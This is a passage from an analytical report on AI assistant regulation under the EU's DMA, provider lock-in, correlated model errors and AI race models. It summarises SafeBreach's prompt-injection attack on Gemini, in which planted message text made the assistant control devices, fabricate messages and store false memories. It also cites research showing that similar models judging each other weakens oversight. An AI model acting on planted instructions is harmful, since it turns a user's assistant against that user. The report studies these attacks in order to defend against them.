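| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |
| Centralised app data | Search what many apps have stored on the phone | Yes |
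| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Structured integration | Do set tasks in other apps, such as drafting an email | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps by imitating taps and typing | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings and control music or video | Yes |

The Commission says it allows certification because of the "sensitive nature" of some functions. The five restricted functions mostly let an assistant act in other apps or combine data from many apps, so it could send a private email or spend money by mistake. Most of the other six only let the user start the assistant and let it run properly.

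Ambient data doesn't fit this explanation. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, it includes continuous background access to the microphone, camera, screen contents and location. An app that can watch the screen can read bank balances and private messages as the user opens them, and these are much of what certification is supposed to protect. Combined with background execution, this access would be useful to a stalker. Google can still require encryption and keep each app's processes separate. It can also ask the Commission to restrict another function if it shows good cause, and ambient data seems the best candidate.

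Wolters Kluwer has the opposite worry, that a slow or hostile certification process could keep competitors weak, because the five restricted functions are the ones a rival most needs to match Gemini.

### One assistant from application to use

Suppose a ten-person company in Ghent makes an AI assistant called Pim. When the next major version of Android is released, Pim can use the six unrestricted functions with its users' consent. For the other five, the company must apply to a new Qualified AI Assistant Programme. Google must publish draft terms for the programme by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. The assessment may take at most four weeks, so if the company applies on the first day, it should have an answer by 29 May, about nine weeks before Google must open the functions.

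The company first has to show that Pim can work out what a user wants and act on it autonomously. Other kinds of apps can apply through a separate process. Google may then test whether Pim:

- checks with the user again before doing anything sensitive or irreversible
- keeps accidental disclosure of data to a minimum
- meets basic security standards for mobile apps
- resists attacks that would make it act against the user's wishes, including prompt injection.

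Google may also ask whether the company keeps up with new kinds of attack and has procedures for checking that Pim resists them. Google needs the Commission's approval for any further test, and Gemini must meet the same conditions.

Wolters Kluwer objects that a regulator can't measure whether something is "adequately hardened" against attack. A certifier could measure this by sending Pim a fixed number of messages with planted instructions. If Pim resisted all of 300 randomly chosen attacks, the certifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed. But if the true rate were 0.5%, an attacker who reached a million Pim users would hijack about 5,000 assistants. Attackers will also invent methods that weren't in the test.

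The company can have Pim judged free of charge by an independent organisation, called a Trusted Certification Authority, instead of by Google. Google must accept the organisation's certificate without adding conditions. But Google approves these organisations and writes the terms of their work. The terms must be reasonable and treat everyone alike, and Google must clear any change to them with the Commission two months in advance.

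Even after Pim is certified, each user has to install it and agree to the functions it uses before it can access their phone. Google can't make Pim's consent screens more burdensome than Gemini's. According to The Hacker News, Google's own services now reach the phone's sensors with fewer prompts and privacy indicators than other apps do, so equal treatment could mean fewer warnings about Pim. Google could also treat them equally by showing clearer warnings for both, as long as the warnings weren't needlessly repetitive.

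A user might then ask Pim to reorder the week's groceries. Pim opens the supermarket's app in a separate virtual window and adds each item to the basket while the user reads the news. The supermarket can hide sensitive screens from Pim. Google may also let developers block automation in parts of their apps, but it doesn't have to. Pim should ask the user to confirm before paying, since that was one of the tests.

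Google can suspend Pim's access to the five restricted functions if it has a consistent body of evidence of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm. It must give that evidence to the Commission and the certifiers. The suspended company can appeal and must get an answer within a month. Losing its main features for a month could ruin a firm that small, and Wolters Kluwer notes that Google's existing system for disabling apps has a record of false alarms. It is also unclear whether a newly discovered flaw counts as a "practice" before anyone has exploited it. If it doesn't, Google may have to leave a vulnerable assistant running.

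Permanent removal is less clear because commentators read the measures differently. The Hacker News writes that Google can never revoke an independent organisation's certificate, but can withdraw its approval of that organisation. Wolters Kluwer writes that Google can revoke any certification.

Finally, Google must let users waive the certification requirement for a particular assistant on a particular phone, and it can't hide the option in the developer settings. The waiver protects small developers from unfair rejection, but it also lets a fraudster bypass every test by talking a victim through the settings.

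The waiver and the unrestricted functions both depend on people understanding what they agree to. In its response to the Commission's draft, Apple (2026) cites a survey in which 205 people were asked to grant permissions to AI agents, and 90% granted more access than the task needed. When an agent wrongly described unnecessary data as required, 78.2% shared it. Apple has a commercial interest in the argument, and people may take more care with their own data than in a survey, but the result is a good reason not to rely on consent alone. A one-day wait before a waiver took effect might stop scams that depend on hurrying the victim, but Google would probably have to convince the Commission that the delay was strictly necessary.

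### What changed between April and July

The Commission published a draft for comment on 27 April 2026. The draft contained no certification scheme. The final text keeps nearly all of the draft's limits on Google in some form, but it lets Google do more to protect users.

| | April draft | July decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks on assistants | Only by neutral third parties, and only in Google's Play Store | Certification for five functions, by Google or independent certifiers |
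| Google's power to restrict who gets access | None | Allowed where the decision provides for it |
| Suspension for serious harm | Not provided for | Allowed with evidence |
| Deadline for most functions | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Deadline for several assistants listening at once | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2028 |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all reports | Public version of the final report on each function, and others if the Commission asks |

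The draft listed 13 functions. The Commission no longer lists proactive suggestions separately, and it now treats access to Google's own apps as part of structured integration, which leaves 11. (Wolters Kluwer counts 12.)

Most functions will arrive seven months later than planned, and simultaneous listening 19 months later. Certification explains only part of the delay. Google doesn't have to publish the certification programme's final terms until May 2027, so the five restricted functions could not have started in January. The other six need no certification, yet Google got the same seven extra months for most of them. Wolters Kluwer presumes that the dates moved because of talks between the Commission and Google.

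During the delay, Android users are exposed to fewer badly secured assistants, but they have no real alternative to Gemini if they want an assistant with deep access to the phone. Scott Morton had supported the draft largely because she feared Google could win the market before rivals got that access.

The change in reporting could also matter for safety. Wolters Kluwer prefers letting rivals and researchers read Google's reports and report problems. The final decision also changes several of Google's duties so that it must provide a result instead of an API. Outsiders can test whether a documented API works as described, but it's harder for them to show that Pim's experience on a phone is as good as Gemini's, so the Commission's own staff have to do more of the checking.

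### Google's objection and the flaw in Gemini

On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argued that assistants already use Android's features safely because phone makers vet them, and that the order gives outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) had already said that the measures include robust safeguards. It also points to user consent and to two EU laws that still apply, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products.

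Google's objection is strongest for ambient data and for assistants whose users have waived certification. It is weaker for certified assistants, because Google can write the security test and suspend assistants that cause serious harm. Daring Fireball's blog post *European Commission* (2026) goes further than Google, but it overlooks the certification scheme when it claims that Google is not allowed to oversee rival assistants at all. Its more practical concern about battery life is reasonable, since several companies' assistants could be listening and running models at once, and no single company would bear the full consequences of draining the battery.

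An assistant made by the platform's owner can also be dangerous. Gemini can read a user's message notifications aloud, and *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, showed that text planted in a message could make it act without the user's knowledge. In demonstrations, a SafeBreach researcher got Gemini to control household devices, start a video call, invent messages from the user's contacts and store false information in its long-term memory. The victim didn't need to install a malicious app.

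Google had already strengthened Gemini's defences after SafeBreach misled the assistant through calendar invitations, but the new method got around them. SafeBreach reported the new flaw on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that it had mitigated the problem. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack. SafeBreach has a commercial interest in finding flaws because it sells security testing, but Google acknowledged this one.

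The finding weakens the idea that phones are safe as long as only the platform owner's assistant has deep access. It also supports Google's concern about extending that access, since the data rivals will be able to receive includes notifications. Google fixed Gemini on its own servers, but a flaw shared by ten companies' assistants would need a fix from each company.

Google's confirmation came 89 days after SafeBreach's report. For a rough estimate, suppose every assistant has one such flaw a year, open for 89 days at a random time. A phone with one assistant is then exposed about 24% of the time. With three assistants that all have the same access, at least one is exposed about 57% of the time (1 − 0.756³). These conditions are invented, and a small company might be slower or faster than Google. But a user who hears about a flaw in one assistant can switch it off and use another, if another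 works well on the phone.

According to Daring Fireball, the most likely outcome is that Google builds everything the order requires and no major assistant uses it, because the EU market alone doesn't justify the work. As a precedent, Apple built ways for other companies to use their own browser engines on iPhones in the EU, but the post says no such browser existed by July 2026. The post also raises the possibility that Google will remove Gemini's deep access from European phones, but says the order probably doesn't allow this.

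### Apple's decision to withhold its new Siri

Apple withheld a product before having to open its functions to rivals. On 8 June 2026, it announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that people in the EU would not get the new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads, but would get it on Macs and the Vision headset.

Apple blames the Commission, which it says rejected every proposal and insisted on giving any assistant nearly unlimited access. Apple says it had proposed a Trusted System Agent, which would stand between other companies' assistants and the phone, and a plan to launch Siri AI while introducing this agent over 18 months.

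The Commission says the decision not to launch Siri AI in Europe was "Apple's and Apple's only". Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked for an exemption (MacRumors, *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's*, 2026).

Apple and the Commission may be describing the same proposal. If Siri AI had launched at once while rivals waited up to 18 months for equal access, Apple could call that a gradual introduction and the Commission could call it an exemption. One possible compromise was for Apple to release each Siri function only when rivals could use it too, but neither side has said publicly whether they discussed this.

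In its response to the Android draft, Apple described a similar "trusted OS agent". To find a flight number, Pim would ask this agent instead of searching the user's email itself. The agent would return only the flight number, check any action Pim proposed and ask the user to confirm where necessary. An attacker who fooled Pim with a planted instruction could then steal less. However, Apple would see every request its competitors' users made and decide which to carry out. To be fair to rivals, Siri would have to go through the same agent, with the same limits and speed.

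Some of Apple's complaints about the April draft were reasonable. For instance, Apple objected that Google would be unable to exclude a company it knew was breaking the law. The July decision partly addresses this by allowing suspension. It does less to address Apple's point that one person's consent can harm others. If a user lets a careless assistant read their messages, the messages their friends sent them are exposed too.

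This was the second such delay. Apple also withheld its first AI features from European iPhones in October 2024 and released them the following April, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. While Siri AI is unavailable in Europe, users there avoid any security flaws it has, but rival assistants on the iPhone also get no new access. The Android decision could change Apple's position, because the Commission has now accepted certification for assistants, having rejected tests of trust in the earlier iPhone case. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably sees AI agents as riskier than connected devices.

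### Sharing search data

The Commission issued a second order the same day. From January 2027, Google must provide other search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, with data about what people search for and click on. Google can charge a fee based on its costs.

The data have to be anonymous. Google must first remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times. It then deletes records with unusually long queries or rare terms, such as full names and passwords. Finally, it makes the remaining details vaguer until at least 1,000 people share the same location, type of device and language. The April draft required groups of only 50. Companies that receive the data must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, pass an independent audit and promise not to identify anyone.

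Google argues that this doesn't protect people well enough. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* explains that the duty to anonymise covers the person searching, but not a person named in the query, who must rely on the GDPR. It also asks what happens if a national data protection authority finds the Commission's safeguards insufficient. The Commission can amend the method later, but nobody can reliably recall data that other companies have already received. The same is true of published model weights, whereas Google can switch off an assistant's access to a phone.

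### Google's court challenge

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it was appealing against both orders at the EU's General Court. The data-sharing order, which made the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), seems to be the more urgent one for Google. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), Google has asked the court for interim relief, reportedly to suspend only the data sharing until the court decides the case.

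To get a suspension, Google must show that it has a credible case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours granting it. The court refused a similar request from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in the only earlier ruling of this kind under the DMA. Macfarlanes thinks Google may have a stronger case because its request is narrower and nobody can take back data once it is shared. The court had not ruled by 2 November; it took about three months in comparable cases. Unless the court grants the suspension, Google has to keep preparing Android for August 2027.

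### Questions for any such rule

Anyone writing a similar rule has to decide who certifies assistants. A platform owner benefits when the competitors it tests fail, while an independent certifier may be lenient to attract more applicants. Regulators could limit both problems by publishing the reasons for rejections and retesting a random sample of approved assistants. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing written before the final decision, proposed linking deep access to certification under the Cyber Resilience Act. That would reduce the platform owner's influence, but general security certification might not include testing for prompt injection. EPICENTER also criticised the lack of any way to revise access as assistants become more autonomous. Google's right to ask for more restricted functions partly addresses this criticism.

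A platform needs to be able to revoke an assistant's access quickly in an emergency, but that power should be hard to abuse afterwards. One solution is to let the platform block an assistant immediately, with the block expiring after a few days unless an independent body confirms it. The block should apply only to the unsafe version, so that the developer can return with a repaired one. A certificate should cover a specific version too, because an assistant that passed may use a different model a few months later.

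A platform's own assistant should have to meet the standard the platform sets for others, and an independent body should check that it does. The Commission has adopted the first requirement, so Gemini must meet the conditions Google sets for other assistants. But if Google both wrote the test and judged Gemini, it might overlook the same weakness twice. An independent certifier could test every assistant against the attacks that worked against Gemini in 2025, along with new ones. The rule also needs a minimum standard, because if Gemini failed, lowering the standard for everyone would treat all assistants equally but leave users less safe.

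The hardest question is who bears the loss if, for example, a planted message makes Pim send €2,000 to a thief. The user may have approved the payment after Pim described it wrongly, the certifier may have missed the flaw, and Google may have given Pim more data than it needed. The Commission's explanation of the Android decision does not address compensation. Apple argues that people and regulators will blame the platform, even when it had little power to refuse access. A fairer rule would assign the loss to whichever company could most easily have prevented it, which here would usually be Pim's developer. But a ten-person firm may be unable to pay thousands of victims at once, so certification could also require insurance. A user who waives certification accepts some extra risk, but the developer should still be responsible, and the user's contacts should still have a remedy if the assistant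 exposes their messages.

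## Judging dependence on one provider

A company that has built its work around one AI model can't change providers as quickly as a phone user can change assistants. DTI's *The future of AI hinges on data portability and APIs* (2025), from a nonprofit that helps people move their data between services, describes businesses whose products all depend on one provider's API. If rebuilding for another provider costs too much, the first can raise its prices or change its terms at will. Lock-in can develop in several ways:

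| What ties the customer | Why it makes leaving hard |
| --- | --- |
| Stored memory | A new assistant starts without the user's history and preferences |
| Connected accounts | The user has to grant every permission again and cancel the old ones |
| Prompts and tools | Staff wrote them around one model's habits and must test them again |
| Contracts | The customer may have prepaid, or may need new security approvals |
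| Defaults | People keep using whichever assistant opens first |

Lock-in becomes a safety problem when a provider's safeguards get worse but its customers stay. Suppose a clinic plans two years ahead and would have to spend €60,000 to change providers. Switching saves it money only if the weaker safeguards cost it more than €2,500 a month. Below that, the provider can neglect safety without losing the clinic. This calculation leaves out any harm to patients that doesn't cost the clinic money.

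### Outages, retirements and cut-offs

Even a customer who is satisfied with a provider can lose the service in an outage. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many companies, kept many users from reaching ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. An office that planned to use Claude's website whenever ChatGPT's was down could have lost access to both.

Customers usually get some warning before a provider retires a model. According to the mid-2026 newsletter *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Anthropic had just retired two Claude models from its API, and every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. The newsletter mentions 60 days' notice as a risk of depending on an API. Sixty days is plenty for a recipe application but may be too short for a hospital that has to check a new model against old patient records.

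A provider can also cut off a particular customer. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude held by Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Governments can cut off whole groups of customers, as the United States did in June 2026 when it limited two Anthropic models to its own citizens.

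### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is a case of lock-in rather than a cut-off, because the department chose to leave while Anthropic was still serving it. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products.

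Much of the difficulty of removing Claude from the Pentagon's software lay in Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting that Palantir runs for the military. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven's prompts and workflows relied on Claude. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a different model was simple. But staff had to detach Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network.

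Switching also carried a safety risk. People who had used Claude for months knew which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about the period just after a switch, when staff would still be looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Accounts of the move conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that all of Maven had moved "months ago". In October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after its deadline. The BBC's sources said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran,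 and described it as part of Maven. Michael had a reason to make the move look smooth, but anonymous contractors may each have seen only part of it.

Michael also said that relying on a single model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He is right, and the same argument applies to a department that replaces Claude with one other model.

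The Pentagon cut its own contractors off from Claude. Anthropic challenged two separate legal designations of the company as a supply chain risk. A judge in California struck one down on 27 August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, which lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The law firm note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that contractors who depend on Claude risk breaking their contracts and losing a service they need. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government was still opposing this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and Anthropic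 agreed to a discount for them in October (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*).

The two courts also disagreed about the risk that a provider will change its model against a customer's wishes. The Washington judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to prevent uses the company disliked. The California judge found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Other buyers face this risk too, because any company that trains and updates a closed model could in theory make such changes. A buyer can reduce the risk by insisting on a fixed version and testing each update before installing it.

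### When two systems fail together

A second provider helps only when it works while the first doesn't. If two systems each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then:

chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that one system's failure tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always fail together. With two systems that each fail 1% of the time, the results over a year of continuous use are:

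| Correlation | Chance that both are down | Hours per year with neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 44 |
| 1 | 1% | 88 |

If two providers are each down 1% of the time and their outages have a correlation of 0.5, the backup fails in about half of the hours when the customer needs it. Both are then down together for about 44 hours a year, which is 50 times the estimate of less than an hour that a buyer would get by multiplying 1% by 1%.

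The same formula applies to wrong answers, but the correlation may be very different. Outages coincide when providers share a data centre or a company such as Cloudflare, while models give the same wrong answers when they have learned the same mistakes. Two companies with entirely separate servers might almost never be down together, yet their models could still give the same bad medical advice.

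### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that one failure could affect them all, just as one disease can destroy a region's crop if every farm grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a failure.

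In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The human evaluators make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire has to take the second name on the same list. With its own evaluator, it would get a fresh opinion on everyone who is left. The theorem needs two conditions:

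- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list.
- A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival more often leaves good candidates behind.

Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose in its own interest, even though both firms would hire better people if neither used it.

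Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm, and that human evaluators rank the best one first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely, the two firms' hires are worth an average of 248.3 in total if each firm uses its own evaluators, and 247.2 if both use the algorithm. But a firm whose rival uses the algorithm expects 123.6 if it also uses it and 122.9 if it doesn't, so neither firm has a reason to switch back to its own evaluators alone.

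The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and both firms would gain if the algorithm were good enough, for example if it put the best candidate first 65% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. These results are reassuring about average hiring quality, but the models don't cover an outage or a flaw that harms every user at once.

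### How similar the models' mistakes are

Kleinberg and Raghavan assumed one shared algorithm, but firms can choose among many models, which should help if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across different companies and architectures.

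Kim and colleagues then had models rank job applicants for up to 20 simulated firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Every firm may have been right to reject some of them, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few alternatives.

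Similar mistakes are especially dangerous when one model checks another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. They then asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship weakened but remained after they accounted for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be right, compared with 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

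Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They could not show what causes this, and they measured similarity using multiple-choice questions. The models they tested are now old, but newer tests suggest the same pattern.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth is roughly:

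n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The result for these three judges is 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.41. A company that pays three providers to check its agent's work therefore gets less than half the independent evidence it might expect.

The errors of the frontier judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight judges, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's independent evidence. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A buyer therefore has to test a panel on the kind of case the buyer needs judged.

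Other recent tests found similar limits:

- In forecasting, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people.
- In programming, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models and found that voting gave less than half of the benefit that independent failures would allow. No combination beat the best single model.
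- In Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

Comparing models two at a time can also underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Calculations from the correlations between pairs had predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and errors in the answer key could account for some of these failures. But the share of problems that every model fails is still the right measure for a buyer who wants to know how often all backups will fail at once.

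### Several suppliers, one base model

Suppose a hospital buys triage assistants from three suppliers so that two can catch the third's mistakes, but all three suppliers have fine-tuned the same open-weight model. Suppose also that the base model is wrong about 0.8% of patients in a way that fine-tuning doesn't correct, and that each supplier's own work adds independent mistakes in another 0.2%.

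The hospital's three assistants are each wrong about 1% of the time, and all three are wrong together in at least 0.8% of cases, or 8,000 per million. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in only one case per million (0.01³). Using the second and third suppliers removes only the mistakes that the first one added, and a tenth supplier would remove nothing more.

Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, did so more than 99% of the time, although no public information connects the two models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats the vendor's name as weak evidence of independence, and recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors, and again after every update.

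Buyers should ask suppliers to name the base model, its version and the company that hosts it. If a supplier refuses, the buyer cannot tell whether a second contract adds any protection.

### What helps a customer leave

Portability partly reduces dependence on one provider. DTI worked with the AI company Inflection on a common format for moving conversation histories. These are fairly easy to move because they are text, but DTI warns that a different model may draw different conclusions from the same history. A user who has told an old assistant about an allergy, for example, should check that the new one takes it into account.

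If an attacker has planted false information in an assistant's memory, as SafeBreach did with Gemini, exporting that memory can also carry the false information to a new assistant. Users should therefore be able to read and correct a memory before they import it. Moving a memory doesn't transfer the permissions an assistant has in other accounts, which is probably good, since a new provider should have to ask for them.

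Businesses need a fallback that they have actually tested. If the main system is down 1% of the time and an untested fallback works on only half of those occasions, critical work stops 0.5% of the time, about the same as with two systems whose failures have a correlation of 0.5. A useful test would go as follows:

1. List the tasks that can't wait, and how long each can stop before someone is harmed.
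2. Choose a fallback with a different base model, and a different data centre and network company where possible.
3. Run both models on a few hundred past cases and count how often they are wrong together.
4. Give both the same harmful requests and the same documents with planted instructions.
5. Move real work to the fallback for a day, so that staff learn its particular mistakes, and repeat this after major updates.

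For tasks that can stop for a day without harm, a written plan for working without AI may be cheaper and more reliable.

Self-hosted weights protect customers best against model retirement and cut-offs, because no provider can withdraw a file that the customer already has. Hugging Face's fallback in July was a self-hosted model. Switching can also be cheap where the work is easy to check. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. But a customer that hosts its own model has to run the machines, install security fixes and filter requests itself. A small clinic may do this so badly that it has more outages than before. It could instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, and move the same weights to another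 host if that company fails.

Any of these remedies can also leave people with weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals helped Hugging Face's investigators, but a school that switched to such a model to save money would have to add protections that a hosted service might have included. The Pentagon left Anthropic because it wanted fewer restrictions. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the department's demand for flexibility and added limits on surveillance only after a backlash from staff and the public.

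Easier switching therefore helps customers who want stronger safeguards as well as those who want none. The risk from customers who want none is a poor reason to keep people locked in, because lock-in also protects careless providers, and a customer determined to avoid safeguards can already download a model. The greater danger is that a customer switching in a hurry during an outage will lose protections without noticing. A hospital can guard against this by deciding in advance which safety tests a fallback model must pass, and by leaving a task to its staff if no available model passes them.

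## Judging what competition and monopoly do to safety effort

When customers can easily switch providers, AI companies have to compete for them. A company might compete by making its models safer, or by releasing them sooner with less testing. Openness affects this choice because it determines how far behind a company's rivals are and how much they can learn from its work.

### Bostrom's argument

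The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that openness makes safety harder. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers developers who promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.

A leading developer with close rivals can't pause for safety work without risking its lead. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still finish first, but a two-month lead wouldn't be enough. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the safeguards. The leader also risks being overtaken if it adopts safety measures that weaken its system, for example by making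 it run a hundred times slower.

Publishing weights probably narrows a lead less than this, because it gives rivals a working model to fine-tune but not the methods for training the next one.

Bostrom also gives arguments for openness. Developers soon find out if a system doesn't work, but they can fool themselves about its safety for much longer, so outsiders may improve safety more than performance. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to rush. Early openness does little harm, because the knowledge would have spread anyway before the dangerous stage.

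The last two arguments conflict, because a developer that plans to close its research later can't credibly promise to share the benefits. The argument about timing has also weakened since 2017. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter stating that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). If the companies are right, the late stage may have begun.

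Bostrom tentatively concluded that developers should share safety techniques, but that sharing code and science could be dangerous near the end of a race.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already built a mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Three numbers describe each team:

- its capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ
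- its safety level, s, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- its enmity, e, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

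Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. The follower therefore compares two values:

value of overtaking = just under s − Δ

value of letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)

The follower holds back as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s × e ≤ Δ. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to:

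leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, or 1 if that is smaller

If the leader chose a higher safety level, it would be worthwhile for the follower to overtake, while a lower level would add risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
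| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the third row, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.7 to win. It values a win by a completely safe rival at 0.8, so it prefers to let the rival win.

The table also shows how Bostrom's arguments for and against openness could offset each other. Suppose openness cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 but also cuts enmity from 1 to 0.2, because the follower expects to share the benefits. Safety then rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Openness avoids reducing safety only if it cuts enmity by at least the same proportion as it cuts the lead.

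More teams usually make the race more dangerous. They shrink the leader's average lead over the team in second place, from a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five.

### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. If µ is 2, so that capability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

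| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
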